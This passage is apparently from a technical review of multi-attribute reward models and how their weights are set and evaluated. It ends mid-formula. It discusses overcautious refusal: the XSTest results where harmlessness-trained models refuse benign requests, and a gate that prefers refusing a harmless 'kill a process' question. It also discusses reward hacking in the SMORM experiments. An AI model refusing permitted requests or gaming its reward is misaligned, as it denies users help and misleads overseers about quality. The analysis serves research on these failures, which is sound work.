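Five reward models scored exactly 90.9% on complexity, and three scored exactly 82.2% on verbosity. Different models would seldom make the same number of mistakes by chance, but they would all get the same accuracy if they always picked the more common label. These high scores may therefore reflect an uneven mix of labels rather than anything the models learned.

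A successful classifier shows that the vector contains information about an attribute, but the final score need not use it. A reward model might distinguish long answers from short ones perfectly and give length no weight. To relate accuracy on MRMBench to training results, Wang, Huo and colleagues trained ten reward models and used each to train a language model. For every attribute, the correlation between the reward model's accuracy and the language model's win rate was above 0.8. But the reward models differed only in their base model and amount of training data, and more data may have improved accuracy on all the attributes at once. The correlations therefore cannot show that a reward model with higher accuracy on correctness, for example, produces a more correct language model.

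### Training on ratings and preferences together

Preference pairs are cheaper to collect than attribute ratings, so single-score models usually have much more training data. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Bradley–Terry and Multi-Objective Reward Modeling Are Complementary*, combine both kinds of data in a model called SMORM. A shared language model f turns each prompt and response into a vector. One linear layer, w_S, turns the vector into an overall preference score, and another, W_M, turns it into the attribute scores. The loss is the sum of the two familiar ones:

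L = −E[ log σ( w_S · f(chosen) − w_S · f(rejected) ) ] + E[ ‖ W_M f(x, y) − l ‖² ].

The first average is over preference pairs, and the second is over rated responses. The list of ratings is l. The two datasets can contain different prompts. Both losses update the shared language model, and only the final layers are separate. After training, a developer can use the preference score, the mean attribute score, or the average of the two as the reward.

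Zhang and colleagues prove that, once training has converged,

mean attribute score ≥ c × preference score − ε,

where c and ε are constants. A response with a high preference score is therefore guaranteed a certain average quality across the attributes. The proof assumes that the vectors are bounded and vary in every direction, and that the covariances between the preference score and the attribute ratings add up to zero or more. Zhang and colleagues consider this last condition natural, because better responses tend to get better ratings.

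The guarantee covers only the mean. Ratings of 4, 4, 4, 4 and 0 have the same mean as five ratings of 3.2, so a response can meet the bound and fail completely on one attribute. Similarly, the covariance condition covers only the sum. If the preference score has a covariance of 0.8 with helpfulness and −0.3 with harmlessness, the sum is positive and the condition holds, even though responses with higher preference scores tend to be less harmless. With a large ε, the bound also gives little information about any particular response.

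By a second theorem, joint training gives both sets of scores a lower expected error than separate training if there is enough data. The theorem assumes that one set of parameters for the shared language model is right for both tasks. This assumption is plausible when the attributes are aspects of general quality, but less so when they conflict.

Zhang and colleagues then tested whether SMORM resists reward hacking, in which a policy raises its reward without producing better responses. They trained reward models on Skywork80K preferences and HelpSteer2 ratings, and used them on prompts from a different preference collection, Unified-Feedback. In one experiment, they trained a two-billion-parameter policy on the reward. In the other, they generated up to 405 responses to each prompt with the policy and selected the one with the highest reward. They used a larger reward model, trained on Unified-Feedback,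 to judge true quality.

Averaging the scores of separately trained single-score and multi-attribute models helped in the first experiment. In the second, it did worse than the single-score model alone because the multi-attribute model was weak. SMORM beat every alternative in both experiments. Its preference score alone worked about as well as averaging that score with the attribute scores, which suggests that the ratings had improved the shared language model. At seven billion parameters, the standard single-score reward model showed no clear reward hacking, but SMORM still did better. The measure of true quality was itself a reward model's score, so these results show agreement with that model, and its blind spots could affect them.

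Joint training also improved the attribute scores on RewardBench. With a seven-billion-parameter model, the better response had the higher mean attribute score 79.9% of the time, compared with 66.0% after training on ratings alone. But RewardBench tests overall preference, so a model whose five outputs all measured general quality could do well on it. The gain therefore does not show that any output measures the attribute it is named for, such as helpfulness or verbosity.

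### When helpfulness and harmlessness share a network

In HelpSteer2, most attributes rise together. Helpfulness and harmlessness, however, often conflict, and in *Understanding Helpfulness and Harmless Tension in Reward Models*, Tanwar and Atanasova examined what happens when one network learns both. They trained each of six small language models (three GPT-2 and three SmolLM2) on the helpfulness part of HH-RLHF, on the harmlessness part, and on both. With three random seeds for each combination, this produced 54 reward models, each of which outputs a single score.

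They tested the models on RewardBench and two similar benchmarks, and calculated how much the mixed models retained of what the specialised models had learned:

retention = |C_HS ∩ (C_H ∪ C_S)| / |C_H ∪ C_S|.

C_H, C_S and C_HS are the sets of test items that the helpfulness, harmlessness and mixed models judged correctly. Retention is the share of items judged correctly by at least one specialised model that the mixed model also judged correctly. It averaged 0.57 on helpfulness tasks and 0.62 on harmlessness tasks. The mixed models kept 96% of these correct judgements on one set of ordinary instruction-following questions, but only 24% on some adversarial questions designed to make a bad answer look helpful.

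These averages overstate the damage. On one of the adversarial sets, the harmlessness models were right 74% of the time, the helpfulness models 23% and the mixed models 21%. The mixed models did about as well as the helpfulness models, but their retention was low because they did not match the harmlessness models. It is unclear whether matching them would have been an improvement. On ordinary questions, the harmlessness models picked the better answer as little as 16% of the time, so their success on adversarial questions may come from a general preference for the less helpful-looking answer.

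The results on XSTest, which mixes unsafe requests with harmless ones that merely sound unsafe, even favour mixed training.

| Training data | Correct when the model should refuse | Correct when it should answer |
|---|---|---|
| Harmlessness only | 98.7% | 5.8% |
| Helpfulness only | 11.5% | 91.4% |
| Both | 86.1% | 63.9% |

The specialised models nearly always favoured refusing or nearly always favoured answering. Only the mixed models could often distinguish when each was appropriate, averaging 75% over the two columns, against 52% and 51% for the specialised models.

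There is still evidence that training for helpfulness and harmlessness together causes interference. On held-out pairs from HH-RLHF, the smallest SmolLM2 model (135 million parameters) scored 70.3% after helpfulness training and 70.6% after harmlessness training, but 64.4% after mixed training. The 1.7-billion-parameter model scored 74.5%, 73.8% and 73.2% respectively, so the gap was almost gone. This suggests that small models lack the capacity to learn both aims well. But the GPT-2 models showed no such trend, and the largest of them had the widest gap.

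Tanwar and Atanasova also looked for the cause inside the networks. For each specialised model, they identified the 10% of neurons with the highest average activation on its own kind of data. When they set the harmlessness neurons to zero, the harmlessness models lost 12 points of accuracy on harmlessness tasks and gained slightly on helpfulness tasks. Zeroing the helpfulness neurons in the helpfulness models lowered accuracy on helpfulness tasks by 7 points and raised it on harmlessness tasks by about 5. They conclude that each set of neurons supports one aim and suppresses the other.

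A simpler explanation is that removing important neurons makes a model's choices more random. Before the removal, the helpfulness models correctly preferred refusing a dangerous request only 0.2% of the time. That figure rose to 14% afterwards, but almost any damage would have raised it. Most of the other large changes also moved accuracy towards chance.

The experiments on shared neurons provide better evidence of a conflict. The helpfulness and harmlessness sets overlapped by about 50%, compared with 30% for randomly chosen neurons. Removing the shared neurons from the mixed models lowered accuracy by 10 points on harmlessness tasks and 4.4 points on helpfulness tasks, while removing neurons found in only one set lowered it by about a point or less. The researchers then copied the shared neurons' activations from each specialised model into the mixed model. They scored each task +1 if both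 copies changed accuracy in the same direction and −1 if they changed it in opposite directions. The average on harmlessness tasks was −0.50, compared with +0.38 for random neurons, so the two kinds of training had given the same neurons conflicting roles. The average on helpfulness tasks was −0.04, compared with +0.09 for random neurons, which is too close to zero to show much.

These results all come from one dataset and from models with at most 1.7 billion parameters, far smaller than the ones companies use. The mixed models were also limited to a single score for both helpfulness and harmlessness. A network can instead have a separate output for each, although both outputs still depend on the same neurons.

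### What interference does to the weights

Suppose the true helpfulness and harmlessness of a response are h and s, but each output picks up some of the other attribute. The helpfulness output is h + a·s, and the harmlessness output is s + b·h. With weights w_h and w_s, the reward is

R = (w_h + b·w_s) h + (w_s + a·w_h) s.

The weights the developer chose are no longer the weights on the attributes themselves. Suppose the developer chose 0.7 for helpfulness and 0.3 for harmlessness, and that a is 0 and b is −0.5. A more helpful answer then gets a lower harmlessness output even if it is equally safe. The reward becomes 0.55h + 0.3s, so one unit of harmlessness is worth 0.55 units of helpfulness instead of the 0.43 the developer intended.

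A developer who knew a and b could correct for them. In this example, raising the weight on the helpfulness output to 0.85 restores the intended trade-off. But the correction works only where the interference is the same. If the harmlessness output penalises helpful detail in medical answers but not in maths answers, the true exchange rate is 0.55 for medicine and 0.43 for maths. The formula has the same weights for both, so a developer who checked only the formula would conclude that the weights were stable.

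Interference can also leave the weights with little effect. If two outputs have equal spreads and a correlation of 0.94, the same correlation as the helpfulness and correctness ratings in HelpSteer2, changing their weights from 0.7 and 0.3 to 0.3 and 0.7 gives totals that correlate with the old ones at 0.99, so the ranking of responses hardly changes. If the correlation is 0.06, as it is for helpfulness and verbosity, the old and new totals correlate at 0.75, and the ranking changes noticeably.

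Some researchers try to separate the attributes inside the network. *BiasReducer* (2026) leaves the reward model unchanged and trains a second, smaller network on the differences between its internal vectors for preferred and rejected responses. This network has one coordinate for each named attribute, and its loss penalizes one attribute's coordinate for tracking another. It also trains on responses in which a single attribute has been raised or lowered, so that the matching coordinate should move more than the rest. The method can separate only the attributes its developers have named, and an unnamed one can still affect several coordinates.

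## How are fixed weights chosen or estimated?

The simplest multi-attribute reward models apply one set of weights to every prompt. Developers can set these weights by hand, search for the set that does best on a benchmark, estimate them from people's choices, or calculate them from the attribute scores. A weight that raises a benchmark score, or one that depends on how consistent a scorer is, may not reflect how much of one quality people would give up to get more of another.

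### Weights tuned on a benchmark

Giving every attribute the same weight is easiest, but it makes sense only if a point matters equally on every scale. A point of verbosity doesn't matter as much as a point of correctness. Wang, Dong and colleagues therefore searched for better weights for the two reward models they trained on HelpSteer2 ratings, based on Llama 3 70B and Nemotron-4 340B. They used these weights to measure the models' accuracy on RewardBench.

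| Attribute | Weight in the 70B model | Weight in the 340B model |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness | 0.65 | 0.30 |
| Correctness | 0.80 | 0.74 |
| Coherence | 0.45 | 0.46 |
| Complexity | 0.55 | 0.47 |
| Verbosity | −0.40 | −0.33 |

The public documentation for *Llama3 70B SteerLM RM* and NVIDIA's larger *Nemotron-4-340B-Reward* recommends these weights to anyone who wants a single reward.

The weight on verbosity is negative in the 70B model, where one extra point of verbosity lowers a response's reward by 0.4 if its other scores stay the same. Losing half a point of correctness has the same effect. In the human ratings, however, verbosity was almost uncorrelated with helpfulness (0.06). The two findings are compatible because the correlation covers all responses, while the weight applies to responses that are equal on the other four attributes. If complex answers also tend to be long, the weights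 on complexity and verbosity partly cancel, and a response one point higher on both gains only 0.15.

RewardBench's contents may also explain the verbosity penalty. One of its four categories tests whether a reward model prefers a refusal to an unsafe answer, and none of the five attributes measures safety. Refusals are usually short, so penalising verbosity may help the model pick them. In that case, the weight partly makes up for the missing safety score, but it would also lower the scores of thorough answers to harmless questions.

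The two models also differ in the ratio of the correctness weight to the helpfulness weight, which is 1.2 in the 70B model and 2.5 in the 340B model, although both were trained on the same ratings. Helpfulness and correctness are so strongly correlated that either pair of weights ranks responses in nearly the same order. The benchmark can therefore barely distinguish the two ratios, and small chance differences can decide which one the search returns. *HelpSteer2-Preference* (2024) even found that a model trained only on the helpfulness ratings scored slightly higher on RewardBench than one trained on all five attributes, 93.0% against 92.4%.

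When Wang, Dong and colleagues used the 70B reward model to train language models, they changed the formula to 0.65 × helpfulness + 0.8 × correctness + 0.45 × coherence. They chose it because it best separated good from bad responses on RewardBench prompts. The formula has no penalty for verbosity, yet responses averaged 1,497 characters after reinforcement learning, compared with 1,514 before.

Li, Chen and colleagues (2026) warn in *ENCORE* that searching for weights on a benchmark risks data leakage, meaning that information from the test questions ends up in the model. The benchmark score then overstates how well the model would do on new questions. With only five weights and 2,985 response pairs, the overstatement is probably small. A bigger problem is that the weights don't come from asking people how much correctness they would trade for brevity. They are the numbers that best reproduce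 RewardBench's labels from one model's attribute scores, and they compensate for errors in those scores.

Such weights can still influence later models. The *Nemotron-4 340B Technical Report* (2024) describes how NVIDIA used the 340B reward model to choose the preferred response from several generated ones when building training data. NVIDIA preferred it to an LLM judge because it was right on 87% of RewardBench's hardest chat comparisons, against 54% for the judge. Tuning five weights could not produce a gap that large, but the 87% was measured on the benchmark that the weights suit best. NVIDIA has since deprecated the hosted version of the model, *nemotron-4-340b-reward*.

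This kind of search assumes that the benchmark has the same mix of prompts as the model's eventual use. RewardBench's overall score is the average of its four categories: ordinary chat, hard chat, safety and reasoning. If safety and reasoning need different weights, the search returns a compromise, which can't be detected from the overall score. Repeating the search within each category would show whether the best weights differ.

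### Estimating weights from choices

Logistic regression estimates weights from the choices people make. For two responses A and B, let dᵢ be A's score on attribute i minus B's. The model is

P(A chosen) = σ( β₁d₁ + β₂d₂ + … + βₙdₙ ).

Fixed weights can be estimated from pairwise comparisons with a Bradley–Terry model whose reward is a weighted sum of attribute scores. The coefficients β are the attribute weights. Increasing response A's lead over response B on attribute i by one point multiplies the odds that a rater chooses A by e^βᵢ, so a coefficient of 0.7 roughly doubles the odds. The ratio βᵢ/βⱼ is the number of points on attribute j that make up for losing one point on attribute i.

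Suppose raters compare 400 pairs. In 200 of them, A is one point more helpful than B and equally harmless, and the raters choose A 146 times, or 73%. In the other 200, A is one point more harmless and equally helpful, and they choose A 176 times, or 88%. Because each pair differs on only one attribute, the coefficients are simply the log-odds of choosing A:

β(helpfulness) = ln(0.73 / 0.27) ≈ 1.0

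β(harmlessness) = ln(0.88 / 0.12) ≈ 2.0.

If the estimated weights make one point of harmlessness worth two points of helpfulness, the analyst can check them against raters' choices. When response A is one point more helpful than response B and half a point less harmless, the two differences cancel, so raters should split evenly. If 70% of them choose A, a plain weighted sum does not describe their preferences.

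The standard error measures how much a coefficient would vary if the analyst repeated the study with new choices. In general, the standard errors are the square roots of the diagonal entries of

[ Σ p(1 − p) d dᵀ ]⁻¹,

where the sum runs over all pairs, d is the list of score differences for a pair, and p is the predicted chance of choosing A. In the example this reduces to 1/√(np(1 − p)), which gives 0.16 for helpfulness and 0.22 for harmlessness. The exchange rate of 2.0 then has a standard error of about 0.39 and a 95% confidence interval from roughly 1.2 to 2.8. If an analyst ran the same study on maths and on medicine, the two exchange rates would have to differ by about 1.1 before sampling error became an unlikely explanation. Halving that margin takes four times as many pairs.

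The weights in this example are easy to estimate because no pair differs on both attributes. If the differences in helpfulness and correctness correlate at 0.94, each standard error is about three times as large as it would be if they were uncorrelated. The standard error also does not account for any bias from omitted attributes, and it is too small if the analyst treats many choices by the same rater as independent.

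Fitting one regression to all prompts assumes that they share the same weights. Suppose the true weight on harmlessness is 1 for maths and 3 for medicine, and the 200 pairs that differ in harmlessness are split equally between the topics. Raters will choose the more harmless answer about 73% of the time for maths and 95% for medicine, which is 84% overall. The regression gives a weight of 1.7 with a standard error of 0.19. Despite the small standard error, this estimate is wrong for both topics and below their average of 2. The attribute-by-context interactions in the stability test would reveal the difference if the analyst had recorded which pairs were about medicine.

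### A check with known weights

Nobody knows human raters' true weights, so it is hard to tell how well a regression recovers them. *Self-Interpretability* (Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues, 2025) avoided this problem by training language models to follow known weights. The researchers made up choices for 100 characters, each of whom bought one kind of thing. Macbeth, for example, chose between two condos that differed in five attributes, such as floor area and ceiling height. The researchers drew five random weights between −100 and 100 for each character, who always took the option with the higher weighted sum. They then fine-tuned GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini on 50 choices per character, without including the weights in the training examples.

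Each model then made 50 new choices for each character, and the researchers estimated the attribute weights from these choices by logistic regression. They divided every attribute difference by the attribute's range, so each coefficient measured the value of going from one end of the range to the other. The estimated weights correlated with the true weights at 0.84 for GPT-4o and 0.87 for GPT-4o-mini. The match may have been imperfect because the models had not fully learned the weights, or because 50 choices are too few to estimate five weights precisely.

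They also don't test the absolute size of the weights. Macbeth never makes a mistake, so if a model copied him perfectly, doubling every coefficient would improve the fit, and ordinary logistic regression would have no finite estimates. Plunkett and colleagues used a Bayesian version that pulls the coefficients towards zero, so the size of their estimates depends partly on that pull, and the relative weights are more informative.

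The researchers also asked the models how heavily they weighted each attribute. These requests were separate from the choices, so the models could not infer the weights from what they had chosen.

| Correlation between reported weights and weights estimated from choices | GPT-4o | GPT-4o-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Original model, before any fine-tuning | 0.10 | −0.01 |
| After learning the characters' choices | 0.54 | 0.50 |
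| After further training on accurate reports | 0.74 | 0.75 |

The original models' reports hardly correlated with the weights, so common sense about what people want in a condo does not explain the fine-tuned models' success. Training on reports about half the characters improved reports about the other half and about 100 new characters whose preferences the researchers had never specified. For these new characters, the correlation rose from 0.46 to 0.71 for GPT-4o and from 0.40 to 0.70 for GPT-4o-mini. Plunkett and colleagues leave open whether the models were introspecting, since learning to choose by certain weights might also teach a model to describe itself as using them.

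Asking a model for its weights is a poor substitute for estimating them by regression. The reported weights had a correlation of 0.54 with the estimated ones, so they account for less than a third of the variation. The regressions worked reasonably well, but each covered one character making one kind of decision. The study did not test whether Macbeth's weights would stay the same if someone reworded the question or offered him condos from a different price range.

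### Weighting by entropy

ENCORE, the method that Li and colleagues propose, calculates weights from the attribute scores alone. Its attributes are ten safety rules, such as respecting privacy and avoiding stereotypes. An LLM judge, Llama 3 70B, rated the responses in about 70,000 preference pairs from 0 to 1 on each rule, and the researchers trained a reward model to predict the ratings. They then calculated the entropy of each rule's ratings,

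H = −Σ p(z) ln p(z),

where p(z) is the share of responses that received rating z. Entropy is zero if every response gets the same rating and highest if the judge uses all the ratings equally often.

Rules with higher entropy were worse at picking the response that people had preferred. The correlation between entropy and accuracy was −0.93. In a longer version of the paper, *ENCORE* (2025), it was −0.94 with a smaller judge and a larger dataset, and −0.89 when the researchers doubled the number of rules. ENCORE therefore gives rule k the weight

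wₖ = e^(−Hₖ/τ) / Σⱼ e^(−Hⱼ/τ),

with τ set to 2. A larger τ makes the weights more equal.

A high weight in ENCORE need not mean much influence, as an example with three rules shows. On the first rule, the judge gives every response the same rating, so the entropy is 0. On the second, half the responses get 0 and half get 1, for an entropy of 0.69. On the third, the judge uses ten different ratings equally often, for an entropy of 2.30. The weights are 0.49, 0.35 and 0.16 respectively. The first rule gets the largest weight, although its ratings don't distinguish any two responses. This does no harm by itself, because a constant rating adds the same amount to every total. Li and colleagues consider constant ratings unlikely, and suggest that they could reflect a confident judgement that every response obeys the rule.

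Entropy also ignores the distance between ratings. Ten ratings spread evenly from 0.80 to 0.89 have the same entropy as ten spread evenly from 0 to 0.9, but if the two attributes are weighted equally, the second has ten times the effective weight.

Li and colleagues support the formula with a theorem about what would happen if a developer learned the weights from preference pairs instead. The slope of the Bradley–Terry loss with respect to one weight is

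∂L/∂wₖ = Σ D · Δₖ.

The sum runs over all pairs. Δₖ is the difference between the two responses' ratings on rule k. D lies between −1 and 1, and is further from zero when the model's current prediction for the pair is worse. If rule k does no better than chance at picking the preferred response, and its ratings are unrelated to the errors that the other rules leave, the positive and negative products of D and Δₖ cancel over many pairs. The slope is then close to zero, so a weight that starts near zero stays near zero during training.

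This works for a rule that does no better than chance, but the proof also wrongly assumes that any rule with maximum entropy does no better than chance. Suppose the preferred responces receive ratings spread evenly from 0.5 to 1, and the rejected ones receive ratings spread evenly from 0 to 0.5. The combined ratings are spread evenly from 0 to 1, so their entropy is at its maximum, yet the rule rates the preferred response higher every time. When training starts with all weights at zero, D has a size of ½ and the average rating gap is 0.5, so the slope is −0.25 per pair and the weight grows quickly.

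The case for penalising entropy therefore depends on the measured correlations, which come from ten or twenty safety rules, two related sources of preference data and judges from one family of models. The formula also reduces weights much less than the theorem does. If a judge uses ten different ratings, every rule gets at least about 32% of the weight of any other, whereas the theorem predicts a weight near zero for an uninformative rule.

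Li and colleagues tested ENCORE on RewardBench's five safety tasks.

| Weighting method | Requests to decline ("Do Not Answer") | Harmless requests that sound unsafe | Average over five tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random weights | 81.6% | 65.3% | 84.2% |
| Equal weights | 79.4% | 70.4% | 85.5% |
| Gating network, which sets weights for each prompt | 77.2% | 73.6% | 86.0% |
| ENCORE | 91.9% | 72.4% | 88.5% |

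All four methods scored at least 97% on the other three tasks, so most of ENCORE's lead comes from "Do Not Answer". A comparable model with a single score averaged 82.7%, which is lower than the average with random weights. Part of the gain therefore comes from splitting the score into rules rather than from the choice of weights.

The evidence from a second base model is harder to use. Li and colleagues report an average of 83.1% for ENCORE and 77.7% for equal weights. But ENCORE's five task scores for this model are identical to those in the longer paper for a different experiment, which used the first base model and only the five rules with the lowest entropy. The average listed for that experiment is 87.3%. The same five scores cannot have two averages, so at least one of the rows contains an error.

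An ENCORE weight reflects how the judge spread its ratings over a whole dataset, not how much the rule matters. The rule with notably high entropy required the model to condemn violence. Most answers have no reason to mention violence, and the judge may have rated those erratically but rated answers about violence well. If so, ENCORE gives the rule a low weight even on prompts about violence, where it is most useful. Recalculating the weights on a dataset with more of these prompts could raise the rule's weight even if nobody's priorities changed.

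### Directions without names

The methods above can weight only the attributes that someone has named and scored. *Rethinking Diverse Human Preference Learning through Principal Component Analysis* (2025) starts from preference pairs with no attribute labels. A language model or reward model turns each prompt and response into a vector φ(x, y), and subtracting the rejected response's vector from the chosen one's gives a difference for each pair. Principal component analysis, a standard method for summarising data with many dimensions, finds the direction in which these differences vary most. It then finds the direction of greatest remaining variation at right angles to the first, and so on. Each direction wᵢ defines a score,

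rᵢ(x, y) = wᵢ · φ(x, y).

The result is a decomposed reward model, which has one score for each coordinate of the vector. To match a particular user or group, a developer fits weights for these scores to a small set of examples. This method can capture qualities that nobody thought to name. The survey *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Model Post-Training* (2025) reports that the first score agrees with the majority's preferences, while others measure different attributes.

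Principal component analysis orders directions by how much the pairs differ along them, which can depend more on the responses than on people's values. Suppose the vectors had only two coordinates, helpfulness and harmlessness, each with a variance of 1, and let ρ be the correlation between them. The directions are then

(helpfulness + harmlessness)/√2, with variance 1 + ρ, and

(helpfulness − harmlessness)/√2, with variance 1 − ρ.

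If ρ is 0.5, the sum has a variance of 1.5 and the difference has a variance of 0.5, so the sum comes first and the leading score measures general quality. If ρ is −0.5, the difference comes first, and the leading score measures helpfulness at the expense of harmlessness. Raters who trade helpfulness against harmlessness at the same rate could produce either result, depending on which responses they compared.

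A developer who fits the weights once also assumes that they apply to prompts unlike the examples. If a user's examples are all about maths, they contain little information about directions that matter mainly in medical answers, but the model will still use the fitted weights on medical prompts. Refitting both the directions and the weights on medical data would not give comparable weights, because the third direction, for example, might measure a different quality. To test stability, researchers would have to keep the directions from one dataset and refit only the weights in each context.

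## How can a reward model change its weights with the prompt?

A reward model can use a gating network, a small network that takes the prompt as input and outputs a set of attribute weights for it. A developer could instead fit separate weights for each topic, such as maths or medicine, but someone would then have to list the topics and sort every prompt into one of them. Other designs have a language model write new criteria for each prompt, or add a description of the user to the reward model's input.

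### ArmoRM step by step

For ArmoRM, Wang and colleagues started from a version of Llama 3 8B that another team had trained as a single-score reward model. They froze its parameters and added a linear layer with 19 outputs, one for each attribute. They fitted this layer with ordinary linear regression on a CPU.

The ratings for the 19 attributes came from eight datasets. Five attributes come from HelpSteer, five from UltraFeedback (such as truthfulness and honesty) and five from a dataset about code. Three others measure overall quality, and only one is about safety. Wang and colleagues rescaled every rating to a range of 0 to 1. No dataset covers all 19 attributes, so the loss skips missing ratings. Some attributes are near-duplicates. For example, helpfulness appears twice because about 200 people in the United States rated HelpSteer, while GPT-4 rated UltraFeedback under different guidelines.

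The gate's weights cannot be negative, so it cannot penalise verbosity directly. That is why Wang and colleagues first subtract a multiple of the verbosity score from each score:

rᵢ′ = rᵢ − λᵢ · r(verbosity).

They used UltraFeedback as the reference dataset when they chose each λᵢ.

The gating network then sets the weights. Its input is the vector that the frozen model computes at the last token of the prompt. Three hidden layers turn this vector into 19 numbers, and a softmax function makes them positive and makes them sum to 1. If gᵢ(x) is the weight on attribute i for prompt x, the reward is

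R(x, y) = Σᵢ gᵢ(x) · rᵢ′(x, y).

The gate takes only the prompt as input, so two answers to the same prompt always get the same weights, and a policy cannot raise its reward by writing an answer that changes them. In a multi-turn conversation, though, the prompt includes the policy's earlier replies, which can affect the weights for later ones.

To train the gate, Wang and colleagues froze everything else and used about a million preference pairs from ten datasets. The loss is the Bradley–Terry loss with one extra number, β:

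−log σ( β · [ R(chosen) − R(rejected) ] ).

The weights sum to 1 and the original scores run from 0 to 1, so one response can lead another by at most about one point. Without β, that lead would give it only a 73% chance of being preferred. β starts at 100, and training adjusts it together with the gate.

The two answers from the first example can illustrate the gate's effect. Suppose the gate weights helpfulness at 0.9 and harmlessness at 0.1 for a maths prompt, and at 0.2 and 0.8 for a risky one.

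| | Helpfulness | Harmlessness | Reward on the maths prompt | Reward on the risky prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer A | 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.85 | 0.50 |
| Answer B | 0.6 | 0.8 | 0.62 | 0.76 |

With β at 10, the model gives A a 91% chance of winning on the maths prompt and a 7% chance on the risky one. One unit of harmlessness is worth 0.11 units of helpfulness in the first case and 4 units, about 36 times as much, in the second.

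The gate also changes the penalty for length, although it has no setting for it. Substituting the adjusted scores into the reward gives

R = Σᵢ gᵢ(x) · rᵢ − ( Σᵢ gᵢ(x) · λᵢ ) · r(verbosity).

If λ is 0.3 for helpfulness and 0.1 for harmlessness, each point of verbosity lowers the reward by 0.28 on the maths prompt and by 0.14 on the risky one. Shifting weight towards harmlessness therefore also halves the length penalty.

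### How much does the gate contribute?

On RewardBench, ArmoRM scored 89.0, and the single-score Llama 3 8B model it was built on scored 83.6. These totals include a fifth category of older test sets, which counts half as much as each of the others.

| RewardBench category | ArmoRM | Single-score Llama 3 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Chat | 96.9 | 99.4 |
| Hard chat | 76.8 | 65.1 |
| Safety | 92.2 | 87.8 |
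| Reasoning | 97.3 | 86.4 |
| Older test sets | 74.3 | 74.9 |

Most of the gain came from hard chat and reasoning. Safety, which Wang and colleagues gave as their reason for varying the weights, improved by 4.4 points, and ordinary chat got slightly worse.

The comparison cannot isolate the gate's effect because ArmoRM also had attribute ratings, a correction for length and more preference data, including 80,000 pairs from a maths dataset that may have helped with reasoning. The results table has no row for the same 19 scores with fixed weights. It does include NVIDIA's 340B model, which has fixed weights and scored 89.3, but that model is about forty times larger and was trained on different ratings. The ENCORE experiments are closer to a direct test. In them, a gate barely beat equal weights and lost to fixed weights based on entropy. A gate can represent any fixed positive weights, so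 its loss suggests that it learned something from its training pairs that did not carry over to the test.

ArmoRM's gate has about 6.3 million parameters, whereas a fixed weighting would have only 19. That is enough for the gate to recognise which dataset a prompt resembles and to learn how that dataset's raters behaved. UltraFeedback, which was labelled by GPT-4, supplies about a third of the training pairs, so many of the trade-offs the gate learns are GPT-4's. The gate may also favour one helpfulness score on some prompts and the other on different prompts simply because each score best predicts its own dataset's labels.

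Suppose that nearly all the training prompts containing the word "kill" come from a dataset of dangerous requests, in which raters preferred refusals. A user then asks how to kill a frozen process on a computer. A correct answer scores 0.9 for helpfulness and 0.7 for harmlessness, because the scorer also penalises the word, and a refusal scores 0.1 and 1. With the maths weights, the answer scores higher overall, at 0.88 to the refusal's 0.19. If the gate outputs the risky weights, the refusal scores higher, at 0.82 to the answer's 0.74. Fixed weights of 0.5 each would have ranked the answer higher.

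Variable weights are useful when the right trade-off differs between prompts and the training pairs show how it differs. To check whether they help, developers could fit fixed weights to the same scores and pairs, then compare both versions on a dataset not used to train either. They could also give each prompt the weights that the gate produced for a different prompt. If accuracy hardly fell, the variation in the weights would be contributing little.

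Developers have reused the design without waiting for such a test. Uğur, Göksu and colleagues (2026), in *Mecellem Models*, describe Muhakim, a reward model for Turkish legal text. Its gate takes only the prompt as input and weights five attributes, including legal accuracy and correct references to statutes. They argue that statutes may matter more in a question about regulations, and precedents more in a question about case law. Weisz, Goldenberg and Sluzhaev (2026), in *Dynamic Reward Synthesis via Contextually Weighted Objective Attribute Raters*, similarly propose combining separate attribute scores with weights that depend on the input. They expect this to give a more stable reward than a single automated score.

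Muhakim also illustrates a problem with using a gated model for evaluation. Uğur and colleagues gave language models 116 legal questions, each with the first 5, 10, 20, 50 or 100 tokens of a reference text. The excerpt was part of the prompt, so a longer excerpt could change the weights as well as the answers. Two models' total scores are comparable at the same excerpt length, because the same weights apply to both. But a model's total could rise from one length to another even if its attribute scores stayed the same. Uğur and colleagues also reported the five attribute scores separately, and those do not depend on the gate.

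### A change of weight or a change of scale?

When a gate gives harmlessness more weight on medical prompts than on maths prompts, the natural reading is that raters care more about harm in medicine. Preference pairs alone cannot confirm this. Under the gated model, the chance that y₁ beats y₂ is

σ( β · Σᵢ gᵢ(x) · [ rᵢ(x, y₁) − rᵢ(x, y₂) ] ).

Multiplying the weight gᵢ(x) by any positive factor cᵢ(x) that depends only on the prompt, and dividing the attribute's scores by the same factor, leaves every predicted probability unchanged. Both responses in a pair answer the same prompt, so no pair compares a score on a maths prompt with a score on a medical prompt, and the labels don't fix one scale relative to the other. Statisticians call this an identification problem because different combinations of weights and scores fit the data equally well.

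In the earlier example, the harmlessness scorer halves every difference between medical answers. If raters trade the two attributes one for one on both topics, the gate can match them by weighting both attributes at 0.5 for maths, and harmlessness at 0.67 and the other attribute at 0.33 for medicine. The exchange rate in the gate's weights doubles, although the raters' priorities are the same on both topics. By correcting the scorer's fault, the gate would beat fixed weights on a benchmark, so higher accuracy is not evidence that people's trade-offs vary.

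ArmoRM's scores are frozen while the gate trains, so its weights have definite values. Their meaning still depends on whether a harmlessness score of 0.8 stands for the same level of harmlessness on every prompt. Developers can check this by scoring responses with known attributes under both kinds of prompt, as in the stability test described earlier.

A change in a single weight can mislead even when the scales are right. Suppose raters are less consistent about medicine, so that all their choices are noisier. Smaller weights would fit those choices better, but the gate cannot shrink all its weights together, because they must sum to 1 and every prompt has the same β. It can instead move half of the weight to an attribute on which the answers hardly differ, such as coherence. The weights on helpfulness and harmlessness then fall from 0.5 each to 0.25 each, but the exchange rate between them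 is still 1, which a developer who tracked only the harmlessness weight would miss. Similarly, if two scores both measure helpfulness, the gate can move weight from one to the other and leave the ranking of responses almost unchanged, so developers should add the weights of such near-duplicates together before comparing prompts.

### Criteria written for each prompt

A gate can choose only among attributes that already have scores. Gupta, Shandilya and colleagues (2024), in *CARMO*, instead ask a large language model to write a list of criteria for each prompt. Their example is a student who asks for an analysis of Napoleon's influence on modern Europe. A reward model that has learned to associate bullet points with thoroughness may reward a shallow outline, whereas criteria written for this request could ask for depth of explanation and logical flow. A judge then scores the response on each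 criterion, and the total is

S = Σⱼ βⱼ sⱼ,

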